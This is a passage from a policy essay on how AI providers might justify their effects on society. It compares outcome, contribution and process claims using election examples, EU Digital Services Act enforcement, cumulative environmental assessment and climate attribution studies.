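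The dressing robot's user can explain what dignity means to her, but a general-purpose assistant has millions of users who disagree about what it means, and it also affects people who have never used it. Habli and colleagues include a general-purpose model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, among their examples, but the evidence they describe is a test of whether attackers could get past its safeguards. They say case studies of real AI systems are urgently needed.

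## Should a claim bound the outcome or vouch for the process?

Neither the BIG argument nor the developers' own frameworks settle what a provider should promise when it defends its effect on society. It could promise that the outcome will stay within a limit, that its own contribution to the outcome will stay within a limit, or only that it is handling the problem competently.

Elections are a useful example. European law already makes large online platforms assess and reduce the risks they pose to elections, so there is a public record of what the platforms, their auditors and the regulator did.

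### Three claims about one election

Suppose a country has 10 million voters, and researchers ask a sample of them when, where and how to vote. Let Y be the percentage who get it wrong, which was about 5 per cent at past elections. A provider whose assistant answers voters' questions could make any of these claims:

- An outcome-bounding claim states that the chance of Y rising by more than d above its baseline is below e. Here d might be 2 points and e 5 per cent.
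- A contribution-bounding claim states that the chance of Y being more than d higher than it would have been without the provider's systems is below e. Here d might be half a point.
- A process-adequacy claim states that the provider competently looks for ways its systems could mislead voters, tracks them and reduces them. It contains no Y, d or e.

Outsiders can check the outcome claim most easily, since a university with a good survey could measure Y without the provider's help. But the claim concerns a probability, so one breach doesn't refute it. Three breaches in ten elections would be strong evidence against it, because that would happen only about 1 per cent of the time if the true chance were 5 per cent. Confirming the claim by counting would take far longer, because researchers would need 59 consecutive elections without a breach to be 95 per cent confident that the chance was below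 5 per cent. The provider would have replaced its assistant many times by then. EUROCONTROL avoided the same difficulty with its collision risk model, but nobody has such a model for elections.

An outcome claim can also be true when a small group is badly affected. Suppose a linguistic minority makes up 5 per cent of the electorate, and the share of its members who are wrong about how to vote jumps from 5 to 25 per cent. Y rises by only one point, which is within the limit. The claim also doesn't identify causes. Y might rise because the government moved the polling stations, or hold steady because a public information campaign made up for a misleading assistant.

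The contribution claim is false if the provider added more than half a point. Nobody can observe the election that would have taken place without the provider, so checking the claim takes an experiment or a model, and usually the provider's own usage records. The claim also doesn't limit the total. If six providers each add 0.4 points and the effects add up, all six claims are true, but Y has risen by 2.4 points, which exceeds the outcome limit. As in the town with the empty site, each contribution could also be close to zero if a rival's assistant would have misled the same voters.

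A process claim can be false only if some standard defines competence. Suppose the provider tested its answers about voting in only one of the country's three official languages. If the standard requires tests in all three, an auditor with access to the records could refute the claim before anyone voted. Without a standard, the provider could still call its testing competent. The claim also doesn't cover whether voters were misled, so the way the election turns out can't confirm or refute it.

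### A law built on process

The EU's Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. According to the summary of Articles 34 and 35 in Rijo's *Explaining systemic risk* (2026), these services must identify, analyse and assess the risks that arise from how companies build them and how people use them. The risks include "negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes". CERRE's *Systemic Risk in Digital Services* (2024) quotes this phrase from the law and proposes benchmarks for judging how platforms manage election risk.

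Companies must assess these risks every year and before launching a feature likely to have a critical impact on them. Article 35 requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures to reduce the risks, and Article 37 requires independent audits. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the rules and can fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

The European Commission's list of the services it supervises, updated in July 2026, includes no stand-alone AI assistant, but the Act shows how process duties work in practice.

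The law does not limit how much harm to an election is acceptable. But the word "effective" refers to outcomes, since a measure is effective only if the risk is lower with it than without it. To comply fully, a platform would need some evidence about outcomes.

### What platforms and auditors reported

The campaign groups Liberties and EPD looked for that evidence in *From First to Second Iteration* (2026), which compares the reports that seven services, including Facebook, YouTube, TikTok and X, published in late 2025 with those of a year earlier. In both rounds, the companies treated civic discourse mainly as a matter of election disinformation spread by bad actors. They said little about how their own ranking systems might polarize opinion, marginalize minority voices or narrow what people see. OpenAI's definition of manipulation has a similar gap because it requires an aim.

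The platforms listed many protective measures, but Liberties and EPD found no baselines, no measured outcomes, and no comparison with what would have happened without them. On a five-point scale from "very weak" to "very strong", they rated Meta "very weak" on whether an outsider could assess its measures, and Google and LinkedIn "weak". The two groups chose their own benchmarks and campaign for stricter enforcement, so others might give higher ratings, but anyone can check whether a report contains a baseline.

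Regulators have not supplied a standard either. The European Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators, must publish a yearly overview of the main risks and how platforms reduce them. In its first report, the board explicitly declined to give guidance or judge whether anyone had complied. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) criticizes the report as largely a "descriptive compilation".

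The auditors therefore had little to audit against. Albert (2025) reviewed all 19 first-round audits in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* and found that on Articles 34 and 35 the auditors mostly checked paperwork, such as whether the platform had documented a process and linked each risk to a measure. When they recommended improvements, they usually asked for clearer policies. For example, three auditors advised clients to write better rules on when a new feature needs its own risk assessment. None said that a particular feature should have had one, which would have meant deciding what counts as a "critical impact".

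Only X received negative opinions on these articles. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendation system, moderation and advertising affected the risks. FTI also thought X should have assessed its policy of leaving borderline posts up but showing them to fewer people as a possible source of risk, not only as a protection. X declined to act on the findings, partly because the Commission was already investigating it, and then hired another auditor, BDO. BDO withheld conclusions on many of the duties under investigation, as advised by an industry group it belongs to. Four other services had received no conclusion on these articles in the first round for the same reason. This practice means that platforms under investigation get less scrutiny from auditors than other platforms do.

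KPMG (2026), itself one of the auditors, reports that positive audit opinions rose from 72 to 79 per cent between the first two rounds, while negative ones fell from 11 to 6 per cent. According to Compact (2026), 19 of the 23 services in the second round still had at least one negative opinion. These figures cover every duty in the Act, including some much easier to check than risk management, so they can't show that elections have become safer.

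### Chargers and elections

Enforcement has gone furthest where investigators could test physical products. In May 2026 the European Commission fined the online marketplace Temu €200 million for an inadequate risk assessment, which relied on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about Temu's own service. An independent laboratory bought products from the site, and a very high percentage of the chargers failed basic safety tests (European Commission, *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Commission used this evidence about outcomes to help refute Temu's claim about its process.

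A similar test would work for some election harms. An investigator could pose as a voter, ask an assistant in every official language when registration closes, and check the answers against the actual deadline. But this wouldn't work for a ranking system that gives one candidate more attention, because nobody has agreed how much attention each candidate should get.

The Commission's main election case has moved much more slowly. Călin Georgescu, a far-right outsider, came first in the opening round of Romania's presidential election in November 2024, and the Constitutional Court annulled the result the next month. Romanian authorities gave the Commission documents describing bot-amplified disinformation campaigns on TikTok. TikTok later reported a network of 27,217 accounts that had tried to promote Georgescu and a political party through mass comments, according to Romania Insider's *European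 Commission still investigating TikTok's interference in Romania's cancelled 2024 elections* (2026).

The Commission opened proceedings against TikTok on 17 December 2024. It suspects failures in how TikTok assessed and reduced election risks, and is examining the platform's recommendation system, its rules on political advertising and its attention to Romania's language and regions (Society for Computers & Law, *European Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on election risks*, 2024). Almost two years later, Gândul's *TikTok riscă o amendă uriașă după alegerile prezidențiale din România* reported that the investigation was still running and that every later European election had added evidence to it. The European Commission's round-up of November's news (2026) lists a preliminary finding against TikTok without naming the subject. Even if the finding concerns elections, TikTok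 can reply before any decision.

Other cases show the same pattern. At the end of November 2026 the Commission made Meta's promises about its complaint tools legally binding. Users will be able to report illegal content within two clicks, down from between 11 and 20. But the parts of the case about the visibility of political content and a tool for monitoring elections are still open, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*. X's €120 million fine in December 2025 was for breaking transparency rules, and X is contesting it in court with the support of the US government, according to Boston 25 News' *EU vows to defend its stand against X*. Political pressure may therefore also be slowing the harder cases.

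### The case against process claims

The main danger is what safety engineers call "paper safety". Feakins and colleagues describe this as a safety case becoming a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what its authors already believed. The platform reports show how this can happen without anyone lying. A company can describe its teams, list its measures, pass an audit of its documents and still not know whether fewer voters were misled.

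A company's risk management can miss a source of harm if the company chooses what to assess. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's first three annual reports mentioned its chatbot Grok as a possible risk, although X had built Grok into the platform. Grok produced the sexualized images that Gomez and colleagues used as a test case. Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X's service or closely related to it. An auditor who only checked whether X had managed the risks it listed would have missed the omission.

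Process-adequacy claims also do not meet Buhl and colleagues' requirement that a safety case reach a conclusion about the outcome, because they conclude only that the procedure was adequate.

### The case for them

The best argument for process claims is that no provider controls an election. Candidates, broadcasters, foreign governments, courts and rival platforms all affect how it goes. A provider that promised a good outcome would be taking responsibility for all of them, and could break its promise without doing anything wrong.

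Promising an outcome could also encourage the wrong behaviour. A platform that had to keep polarization below a limit might do it by hiding the angriest party's posts. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said the TikTok case aimed to ensure that the result reflected the citizens' choice, with no technology executive intervening because of "their own preferences" (quoted by Dumitrescu, in *TikTok risks fine worth 6% of global turnover*). Making a company responsible for the political outcome would give it a reason to intervene.

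Publishing the process also has some value. The Knight Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* (2025) calls the first round of reports an important step towards transparency and accountability, because major platforms had never had to publish such assessments. Without the published reports, critics could not have shown that baselines were missing.

Engineers rely on process evidence even when they make claims about outcomes. Feakins and colleagues point out that people trust aircraft engines because of careful decisions throughout their design, not only because the engines passed their final tests. Process evidence can therefore support a safety claim if an argument connects it to the outcome.

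### Which duties can providers and deployers carry?

Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) argue for process duties in the neighbouring field of AI fairness in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*. They focus on society-wide unfairness, such as many AI-assisted decisions adding up to worse healthcare for a minority. They distinguish providers from deployers, who build a provider's model into an application that people use.

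They reject rules that require a provider to achieve set outcomes, such as a minimum ratio between the rates at which a model selects people from different groups. Fairness depends on how the model is used, which the provider often doesn't know. A model that could not produce racist language, for instance, might be useless for finding the clauses in old property deeds that barred people of certain races from buying homes.

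Raman and colleagues think providers can reasonably pay for research into how their training decisions affect later applications, and disclose who uses their models and for what. Disclosure would let outsiders see where many decisions depend on one model, so that the same flaw might lead to one person being refused a job, a flat and a university place. Deployers are closer to the public, so they can report which social groups use a system, how it personalizes its answers and what people use it for. They can also test it before and after release, with real as well as artificial data, and let outsiders test it too. Raman and colleagues consider evidence gathered after release essential for assessing society-level harm. They warn that users' incident reports miss harms too subtle or widespread for one person to notice.

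In an election, this would mean a provider disclosing which campaign consultants and news sites had built on its model. A deployer would report how many voters asked its chatbot about candidates, and whether the chatbot adjusted its answers to a user's apparent politics. Such records could also help a government identify its opponents, and Raman and colleagues acknowledge that demands for data can deepen surveillance.

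The argument against outcome duties is strongest for a company that only supplies a model. OpenAI also runs ChatGPT, which makes it a deployer with direct evidence of how people use its system. It therefore knows more about the context of use than a pure supplier does, and could reasonably promise more.

### Indicators, triggers and promised responses

A provider could try to combine the two kinds of claim by publishing indicators of harm, setting a level for each that triggers action, and committing in advance to a particular response. This can still be only a promise to manage the problem. It becomes a safety claim if a reader can work out the most harm the provider is likely to cause before the response takes effect, and if someone with the authority to accept that amount of harm has done so.

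Suppose that in the earlier example of a country with 10 million voters, people ask the provider's assistant 50,000 questions a day about how to vote during a six-week campaign. Once a week, independent testers ask it 2,000 such questions in each official language. If more than 1 per cent of the answers in any language are wrong, the provider has a day to replace all the assistant's answers about voting with a link to the election authority. The test should rarely miss a serious problem, because an error rate of 2 per cent would produce about 40 wrong answers, and any number above 20 triggers the replacement.

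In the worst case, the fault begins just after a test and lasts eight days, during which voters ask 400,000 questions. If 10 per cent of the answers are wrong, each wrong answer goes to a different voter, and one in five of those voters believes it, the assistant misleads 8,000 people. If each of them misinforms one other person (a spillover), the total is 16,000, or 0.16 points on Y. This is well below the provider's limit of half a point.

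A critic should challenge the 10 per cent figure, because every answer about the election date could be wrong if the government changed the date and the assistant kept giving the old one. If all 400,000 questions were about the date, the same calculation would give 1.6 points, more than three times the limit. Daily tests would shorten the worst case to two days and reduce the result to 0.4 points. Over the remaining 40 days, errors too rare to trigger a response, at up to 1 per cent of answers, would add about 0.08 points, so the claim would still narrowly hold after one such failure.

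The provider has now made a contribution-bounding claim and supported it with process evidence. The claim still doesn't cover what rivals do, and it depends on assumptions about belief and spillover that somebody would have to measure.

A provider might count how many positions its assistant mentions on each campaign issue, and promise a review by senior staff if the number falls by a fifth. This hybrid also has an indicator, a trigger and a response. But nobody knows how much voters' opinions narrow when an assistant's answers do, and the review might change nothing. This is a management claim, and the provider shouldn't present it as showing that the assistant's effect on opinion is safe.

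Two examples under the Digital Services Act show how each part of a hybrid claim can fail. TikTok reported in its 2026 assessment that it had labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, note that it was unclear whether this was all the AI-generated video on the platform. Without the total, a rise in the number could mean better detection or more synthetic video. In a separate case about addictive design, the Commission's preliminary view was that TikTok had ignored obvious indicators, such as how long children use the app at night (Digi24's *Comisia Europeană*).

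Triggers and responses can also be too weak. Lewis Silkin's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds Temu In Breach Of The Digital Services Act* (2026) describes evidence that traders could commit many serious infringements before Temu suspended any of their stores, and could then keep selling through others. Temu also failed to add inspections and moderators as its listings grew, so its controls became weaker relative to the risk. These findings are preliminary, and Temu can still contest them.

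In October 2026, the Commission accepted a plan to address Temu's earlier breach. Temu has four months to carry it out, with an independent audit. The Commission will then judge whether the measures limit the risk to consumers, according to Fakti.bg's *EC: Temu does not adequately check the safety of goods*. This test is stricter than any that auditors have applied to platforms' measures on elections.

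Someone also has to choose the trigger. A company that chooses its own has a reason to set it where it will seldom have to act, and publishing the trigger may help a manipulator stay just below it. For voting information, an election authority could set the level with little controversy, since nobody defends giving voters the wrong date. For variety of opinion, a management claim may be the most a provider can honestly make for now, but it can still be useful. The EPA's refuge rules for Bt crops are also a management claim by this test, and the agency considers them largely successful.

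## How do environmental assessors judge one project's part in combined damage?

The provider in the voting example could keep its own contribution under half a point without knowing what its rivals added. Environmental assessors have to consider other projects, because the fish in a river respond to everything that people take out of it or put into it. Since the 1970s, governments have required developers or public agencies to study a project's likely effects before it goes ahead. The part of that study called cumulative effects assessment covers the combined damage from many projects. It separates what one project adds (the increment) from what everyone has done (the total).

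The Council on Environmental Quality is the White House office that guides federal agencies on environmental reviews. In *Considering Cumulative Effects Under the National Environmental Policy Act* (1997), it warned that the worst environmental damage may come from many individually minor effects. It cited a report that decisions by more than 400 agencies might affect a single mile of the San Francisco Bay delta.

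### Adding up the demands on a river

The council's handbook divides the work into eleven steps. In a hypothetical example of how the main steps fit together, a mining company wants to pump out 10 per cent of a river's natural summer flow.

The assessor first chooses what to protect, here the river's trout. Canadian assessors call this a "valued ecosystem component". *The Impotence of Cumulative Effects Assessment in Canada* (Duinker and Greig, 2006) dates the term to the early 1980s, when assessors wanted to focus their studies. Earlier studies had tried to cover every environmental value and had examined few properly.

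Assessors then set limits in space and time. The council advises them to follow natural boundaries rather than administrative ones, and to extend the area to the point where the trout are no longer significantly affected. Assessors should also look past the mine's closure, because pollution can outlast it. But Christofi (2023), in *Smart cities and cumulative effects on fundamental rights*, notes that it is hard to single out any effect as significant in a large area, and that conclusions about long periods are less certain.

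The assessor then fixes a baseline, which for this river is the flow before anyone pumped from it, and lists the other demands on the water. Farms take 30 per cent of the natural flow and a town takes 15. A brewery has a permit for another 8 per cent but hasn't opened yet. Together, these past, present and foreseeable projects would take 53 per cent, and the mine would raise the total to 63. The trout decline once more than 70 per cent of the flow is gone, so the mine passes.

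The answer depends on which projects the assessor counts. If the assessor also counted a proposed housing estate that would use 9 per cent of the river's natural flow, the total would be 72 per cent and the mine would fail. The answer depends just as much on the baseline. If the assessor treated today's flow, which is 55 per cent of the natural flow, as normal, the brewery and the mine together would need only a third of it, and the assessor would see no problem.

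Effects don't always add up this simply. The council gives the example of a river that receives both nutrients and heated water. Together they cause an algal bloom and use up more oxygen than they would separately. Other effects partly cancel each other out.

Assessors of cumulative effects judge only whether there is room for one more project. Working out how much of the total damage each project caused is a job for attribution methods like those of climate science. Duinker and Greig imagine a stream whose fish are unharmed as long as no more than 70 per cent of the water is removed. One project takes 40 per cent and another takes 35 per cent. Each would be harmless alone, but together they take 75 per cent and devastate the fish. A reviewer who considers each project only by itself will approve both. A reviewer who assessed them together would refuse whichever came second, even if it was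 the smaller one, so in practice the room goes to whoever applies first. In AI, that rule would favour the companies that already have the most users.

### The legal duty, and how the United States weakened it

Since 1970, the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) has required US federal agencies to assess the environmental effects of their decisions. In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality issued regulations that defined cumulative impact as the effect of an action's own increment "when added to other past, present, and reasonably foreseeable future actions", whoever undertook them. An agency therefore had to consider projects that it neither ran nor approved, and critics say an AI provider cannot do the same.

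Canada's Environmental Assessment Act of 1995, a predecessor of its current Impact Assessment Act, required assessors to consider effects likely to result from a project "in combination with other projects or activities" that people had carried out or would carry out. Advice from the federal assessment agency in 1999 extended this to reasonably foreseeable projects. The European Union's directive on environmental impact assessment, as Christofi describes it, covers other "existing and/or approved projects". On that wording, an assessor would not count a project that is foreseeable but not yet approved.

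The American regulations, which the Council on Environmental Quality issued under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), no longer exist. In *Marin Audubon Society v. FAA* (2024), a federal appeals court held that the council had no authority to issue binding NEPA rules, and in January 2025 President Trump directed it to rescind them, according to Venable's *CEQ Formally Rescinds Its NEPA Implementing Regulations* (2026). The council did so through *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2025), an interim rule that took effect on 11 April 2025 and became final in January 2026. NEPA remains in force. Each agency had until the end of February 2026 to write its own procedures, according to ENR's *Trump White House Rules to Implement NEPA Reviews Are Officially Rescinded*.

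The US Supreme Court also narrowed what NEPA requires. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (May 2025), it ruled 8–0 that the agency reviewing the Uinta Basin Railway didn't have to study projects separate from the railway in time or place, whether "upstream" projects that would supply its freight or "downstream" projects that would receive it (SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*). *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County* (Kranz and Perls, 2025) adds that the ruling also covers projects outside the agency's control, and that courts must give agencies substantial deference when they examine environmental reviews.

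The ruling was about which other projects a review must cover, which is slightly different from assessing the state of a river after everyone's combined effects. But if an agency can leave out separate projects and courts defer to its choice, it has much less reason to add up their effects. Mondaq's *Supreme Court Holds That Agencies Have Substantial Discretion* points out that it remains unclear how far agencies may still consider such projects if they want to.

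If every agency, or every AI provider, looks only at its own project, nobody is responsible for the total damage. The Court's position still has some appeal, because it seems unfair to hold anyone responsible for what they can't control, and a provider could make the same argument about its rivals.

### Why project-by-project review missed the damage

Cumulative assessment worked badly in the United States even when the rules were in force. According to the council's handbook, McCold and Holman studied 89 short environmental assessments that agencies announced in the first half of 1992. Only 35 mentioned cumulative effects, and nearly half of those gave no evidence for their conclusions. Agencies prepared about 45,000 of these short assessments in a typical year, compared with 450 full impact statements.

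Duinker and Greig concluded that cumulative effects assessment in Canada was "doing more damage than good", because it gave people the false impression that someone was looking after the environment as a whole. Developers wanted approval at the lowest cost, and could reasonably ask why they should study other companies' future projects. Duinker and Greig know of assessors who tried to get other developers' plans and failed, and cite a case over the Cheviot mine in Alberta. Assessors also tended to finish the ordinary study first and then add a token chapter on cumulative effects, although the fish in a river are affected by a power plant, upstream pollution and weekend anglers all at once.

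Duinker and Greig base these criticisms on about two decades of professional experience rather than a formal review of cases, and they give few examples. Others in the field reached similar conclusions. Dubé writes in *Assessing Cumulative Effects of Canadian Waters* that assessment by industry applicants failed to track accumulating change against limits.

In *Yahey v. British Columbia* (2021), the Blueberry River First Nations, who have rights under Treaty 8, a treaty with the Crown, sued the province over industrial development in their territory. The trial judge found that the province had infringed the treaty by "permitting the cumulative impacts of industrial development to meaningfully diminish" their exercise of those rights. According to Hamilton and Ettinger (2021), in *Yahey v British Columbia and the Clarification of the Standard*, this was the first time a court had based a treaty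 infringement on the combined effects of many projects. The infringement came from decades of policies and permits rather than from any specific project, as Terry, Fortier and colleagues (2021) explain in *B.C. Supreme Court rules that cumulative effects of industrial development infringed treaty*.

The judge also concluded that the province hadn't adequately considered cumulative impacts on treaty rights in its decisions. She barred it from authorizing further activities that unjustifiably infringed those rights, but suspended the order for six months and left existing approvals in place (McCarthy Tétrault's *BC Supreme Court Rules Cumulative Effects of Industrial Development Infringe Treaty Rights*).

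The case answers one of the critics' points about jointly caused harm. The court could find the combined damage unlawful without working out each company's share, because it held responsible the public body that had permitted all of them. It also needed no numerical limit, because the test was whether development had "meaningfully" diminished the treaty rights. But the treaty had already established what deserved protection and who could sue. By contrast, nobody has promised the town's residents a variety of ideas, and none of them could easily show a personal injury. *Beyond the individual*, an article on AI's societal harm, proposes rights to information and to a court hearing that wouldn't depend on showing individual harm.

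### A public body that holds the total

Duinker and Greig think the main remedy is to take cumulative assessment away from individual projects. A public body would study a whole region, work out what its rivers and wildlife can withstand, and use the results in planning. Project reviews could then refer to a total for the region.

Since 2001, the EU's directive on strategic environmental assessment has required public authorities to assess the cumulative effects of certain plans and programmes before adopting them. Christofi sees two advantages over project reviews. The authority must consult other environmental bodies, which may hold useful data, and it can use scenarios where it lacks the data for a precise forecast. But authorities still often have too little data and expertise, so moving the job to a public body might not solve the problem.

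For AI, this would divide the work between providers and a public body. Each provider could put the same set of questions to its assistant, including one about the empty site, and file the answers with the public body. The body would pool the answers and measure how much rival assistants favoured the same ideas. It could also survey residents to measure how much their own proposals had narrowed. A provider could then argue that its systems were acceptable *given* the published total, much as defence contractors may argue that system A is safe given the configuration of system B.

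The public body would have to control the order in which providers add their increments. If the invented river stood at 63 per cent and three companies each applied to add another 5 points on the same day, each could truthfully report a total of 68, but together they would take it to 78. An authority can make river projects queue because they need permits, whereas rival providers update their models whenever they like.

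### Where the transfer to AI breaks down

Researchers have tried to apply the method to digital systems, but they disagree about what it should protect. Christofi's study of "smart cities", which use sensors and algorithms to run services, proposes protecting fundamental rights. A city might put cameras at busy junctions for security, then sensors in parks to see how people exercise, then noise meters that dim the street lights when people are loud at night. Each project might intrude on privacy only as much as its purpose justifies, while together they leave people watched wherever they go. Rights are a sensible place to start because the law already lists them, but it is hard to say whose rights are infringed when 1,000 residents freely choose among the same five ideas.

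*The silent accumulation* (Šucha, 2026) compares everyday AI systems to low-level pollutants such as lead. Šucha chooses to protect mental capacities, including attention, emotional self-control and independent decision-making, and suggests tracking them through existing surveys and school tests. But a survey of attention spans would not detect a town losing its newspaper or 35 of its 40 ideas. Šucha also acknowledges that the comparison with pollution has limits, because people use technology consciously and can respond to it in ways they can't respond to lead.

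Assessors also need a list of the other projects. Christofi cites a study that counted 321 smart-city initiatives in Amsterdam, with no central strategy behind them. The city now requires anyone who collects data with devices in public spaces to report the devices to a register. Christofi calls the register a first step towards examining cumulative effects, and also recommends publishing the impact assessments that EU data protection law requires for high-risk projects, since the law doesn't require publication. Nobody keeps a similar register of which AI assistants a town's residents use, and for what.

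Some proposals would make each developer fill this gap. Šucha wants developers to map how their system interacts with others its users already encounter, and to assess whether it might push a population past a critical level. *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework for AI systems* (2022) suggests that anyone assessing a customer-service chatbot should consider how it and the many similar systems in its sector together affect jobs. These are good questions, but developers are the least able to answer them, because mining companies couldn't get one another's plans and rival AI developers are unlikely to do better.

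Finally, Šucha says there are no established metrics or thresholds for what would count as a "dangerous level" of attention fragmentation. Existing studies of technology and attention have found mostly small correlations. Šucha therefore proposes a first phase of about three years to test whether people's total exposure to AI predicts differences in these capacities. If it doesn't, the case for intensive regulation would weaken.

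Environmental assessors often lack thresholds too. When they do, the Council on Environmental Quality tells them to compare the combined damage with national, regional or community goals. Duinker and Greig argue that public consultation shouldn't set limits for fish, since a river's tolerance doesn't depend on what people think, but that it might work well for social and cultural values. A town could hold a meeting to decide how varied it wants its proposals to be. Duinker and Greig also quote Ziemer's 1994 warning that a "threshold" is often just the point at which the public becomes alarmed enough to demand action. People notice when a river runs low, but the residents may never become alarmed about the empty site, because each proposal they read is good.

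## Could climate attribution methods divide a harm among AI providers?

Environmental assessors rarely work out how much of a combined harm each contributor caused. Climate scientists have tried to do this for heatwaves, and lawyers have begun taking such claims to court. If the same methods worked for AI, a regulator could tell each provider how much of a town's lost variety, or how many misinformed voters, it was responsible for.

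### The fraction of attributable risk

Heatwaves happened before people warmed the climate, so scientists usually can't say simply that warming caused a particular one. They compare two probabilities. P₁ is the chance, in today's climate, of a heatwave at least as hot as the one that occurred, and P₀ is the chance in a climate without human-caused warming. The fraction of attributable risk is 1 − P₀/P₁.

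Suppose such a heatwave had a 1 per cent chance of happening in any year before the warming and has a 3 per cent chance now. The fraction is 1 − 1/3, or two-thirds. On average, warming accounts for two of every three such heatwaves, though nobody can say which two. *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability* (Callahan and Mankin, 2025) traces the legal use of this idea to a 2003 article by the climate scientist Myles Allen. Under this approach, if warming has tripled the risk of a flood, the people who caused the warming would owe two-thirds of the damage.

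Quilcaille, Gudmundsson and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic attribution of heatwaves to the emissions of carbon majors*, applied the comparison to 213 heatwaves from an international disaster database. For each one, they averaged the temperature over the affected region and dates. They then used weather records and climate models to estimate how warming changes the odds of such a temperature, and compared the odds at the time of the event with those in the climate of 1850–1900. Warming made the median heatwave of 2000–2009 about 20 times more likely, an attributable fraction of 95 per cent, and the median heatwave of 2010–2019 about 200 times more likely, a fraction of 99.5 per cent. At the low end, a heatwave in India in May 2006 became only 22 per cent more likely, a fraction of 18 per cent.

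The attributable fraction can be fairly certain even when the probability ratio used to calculate it is not. For the 2021 heatwave in the north-western United States, the central estimate is that warming multiplied the probability by more than 10,000, but the lower bound is only seven. The fraction is 99.99 per cent on the first figure and 86 per cent on the second, so warming was the main cause either way.

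However, the fraction of an event's risk attributable to warming can differ from the fraction of its damage that warming caused. Callahan and Mankin point out that harm to people often depends on an event's intensity and rises faster than temperature. The fraction of risk also treats warming as a single cause, so dividing the harm among the companies that contributed takes further steps.

### From warming to a single company

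Callahan and Mankin estimated how much money the world lost between 1991 and 2020 because of extreme heat from the emissions of 111 fossil-fuel companies. They ran a simplified climate model with all historical emissions, then ran it again without one company's emissions, a "leave-one-out" experiment. The difference between the two runs is the warming attributed to that company. For Chevron it was about 0.025 °C, out of more than 1 °C in total.

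Next, they used more detailed climate models to convert global warming into extra heat on the five hottest days of the year in each region. Finally, they converted the extra heat into lost income, using a statistical relationship between heat and economic growth in regions around the world from 1979 to 2016. They allowed for the recovery that usually follows within two or three years of a heatwave.

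Chevron's emissions caused an estimated $1.98 trillion in losses, with a 90 per cent range of $0.79 trillion to $3.57 trillion. The 111 companies together accounted for $28 trillion. The separate estimates for the five largest companies add up to $9.4 trillion, close to the roughly $9 trillion estimated by removing all five at once. Each extra percentage point of global emissions since 1850 adds roughly $834 billion in losses.

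The results for single events are much less certain. Callahan and Mankin's central estimate is that Chevron's emissions cost Russia $2.8 billion in the 2010 heatwave, but their range runs from a gain of about $1 billion to a loss of $7.7 billion.

Quilcaille and colleagues traced their 213 heatwaves to 180 "carbon majors", which include companies and state producers such as the former Soviet Union. These producers account for about half of the increase in the heatwaves' intensity since 1850–1900. Carbon Brief's *Study links world's top oil and gas firms* reports that Saudi Aramco's emissions made 51 of the heatwaves at least 10,000 times more likely, but made the heatwaves only 0.04 °C hotter on average.

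Those two findings are compatible because the first is a multiple of a tiny probability. Suppose a heatwave had one chance in a billion each year before the warming and has one in 100 now, and a company's emissions account for one chance in 100,000. The company has multiplied the original probability by about 10,000 but accounts for only a thousandth of the present one. A critic of an AI provider could calculate an equally alarming multiple for any harm that was almost unknown before AI. Such multiples are also hard to estimate. Scientific American reports that many of the company-level figures are highly uncertain, largely because the most extreme heatwaves are so rare.

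Companies' contributions to the chance of a heatwave don't add up as neatly as their contributions to temperature, because each company's effect on that chance depends on how much everyone else has already warmed the planet. Quilcaille and colleagues therefore calculated each company's contribution twice, once by removing it from the full set of emitters and once by adding it to a world with none of the others, and took the average. They then checked that these averages, together with the contribution of everyone else, added up to the total probability. They did for all but one of the 214 heatwaves tested, and the team dropped the exception.

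### The farmer and the power company

Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a farmer and mountain guide, part-owns a house in Huaraz, a Peruvian city below a glacial lake. In 1941 the lake burst its banks, and the flood killed several thousand people. Lliuya argued that warming was melting the glacier into the lake and could cause another flood. He sued RWE, a German energy company, for a share of the cost of protecting his house equal to RWE's share of global emissions. He first put RWE's share at 0.47 per cent, and later at about 0.38 per cent of industrial carbon dioxide.

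A court in Essen dismissed the claim in 2016. It reasoned that the flood risk would remain even if RWE's emissions disappeared, and that nobody could trace one person's harm to one emitter because emissions from countless sources mix in the air.

The appeal court, the Oberlandesgericht Hamm (2025), rejected both points. The Essen court had asked whether the danger would have disappeared without RWE's emissions, but the appeal court asked whether it would have been the same. Lliuya argued that every fraction of a degree of warming melts more ice. If so, RWE's emissions were a necessary condition of the danger as it actually existed, even though they could not have caused it alone.

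The Hamm court also found RWE's 0.38 per cent contribution significant, because RWE ranked 23rd of the 81 largest emitters and none of the others contributed more than 3.6 per cent. To show that this finding would not expose everyone to lawsuits, the court calculated the average German's contribution at 0.0000000628 per cent, according to Lexxion's *C2LI Litigation Brief #2/2025* (2025). An emitter that refuses to prevent the damage can therefore owe its proportion of the cost of prevention, as Slaughter and May's *German court dismisses landmark climate case against energy company* explains.

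Lliuya still lost. German law let him act only against an imminent threat to his property. The court accepted its own expert's estimate of around a 1 per cent chance that a flood would reach his house within 30 years, and found no serious threat. It therefore never tested the climate science, and it assumed that Lliuya's facts were right when it reached its conclusions about RWE's responsibility. The judges did not allow a further appeal, although CMS's *Hamm Higher Regional Court dismisses Lliuya v RWE climate action* notes that he could still challenge that refusal.

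A claimant against an AI provider could fail at the same point. Someone has to show that a harm is happening or about to happen before it can be divided among providers, and no study has yet shown that AI has narrowed opinion across a country.

### Two providers, one harm

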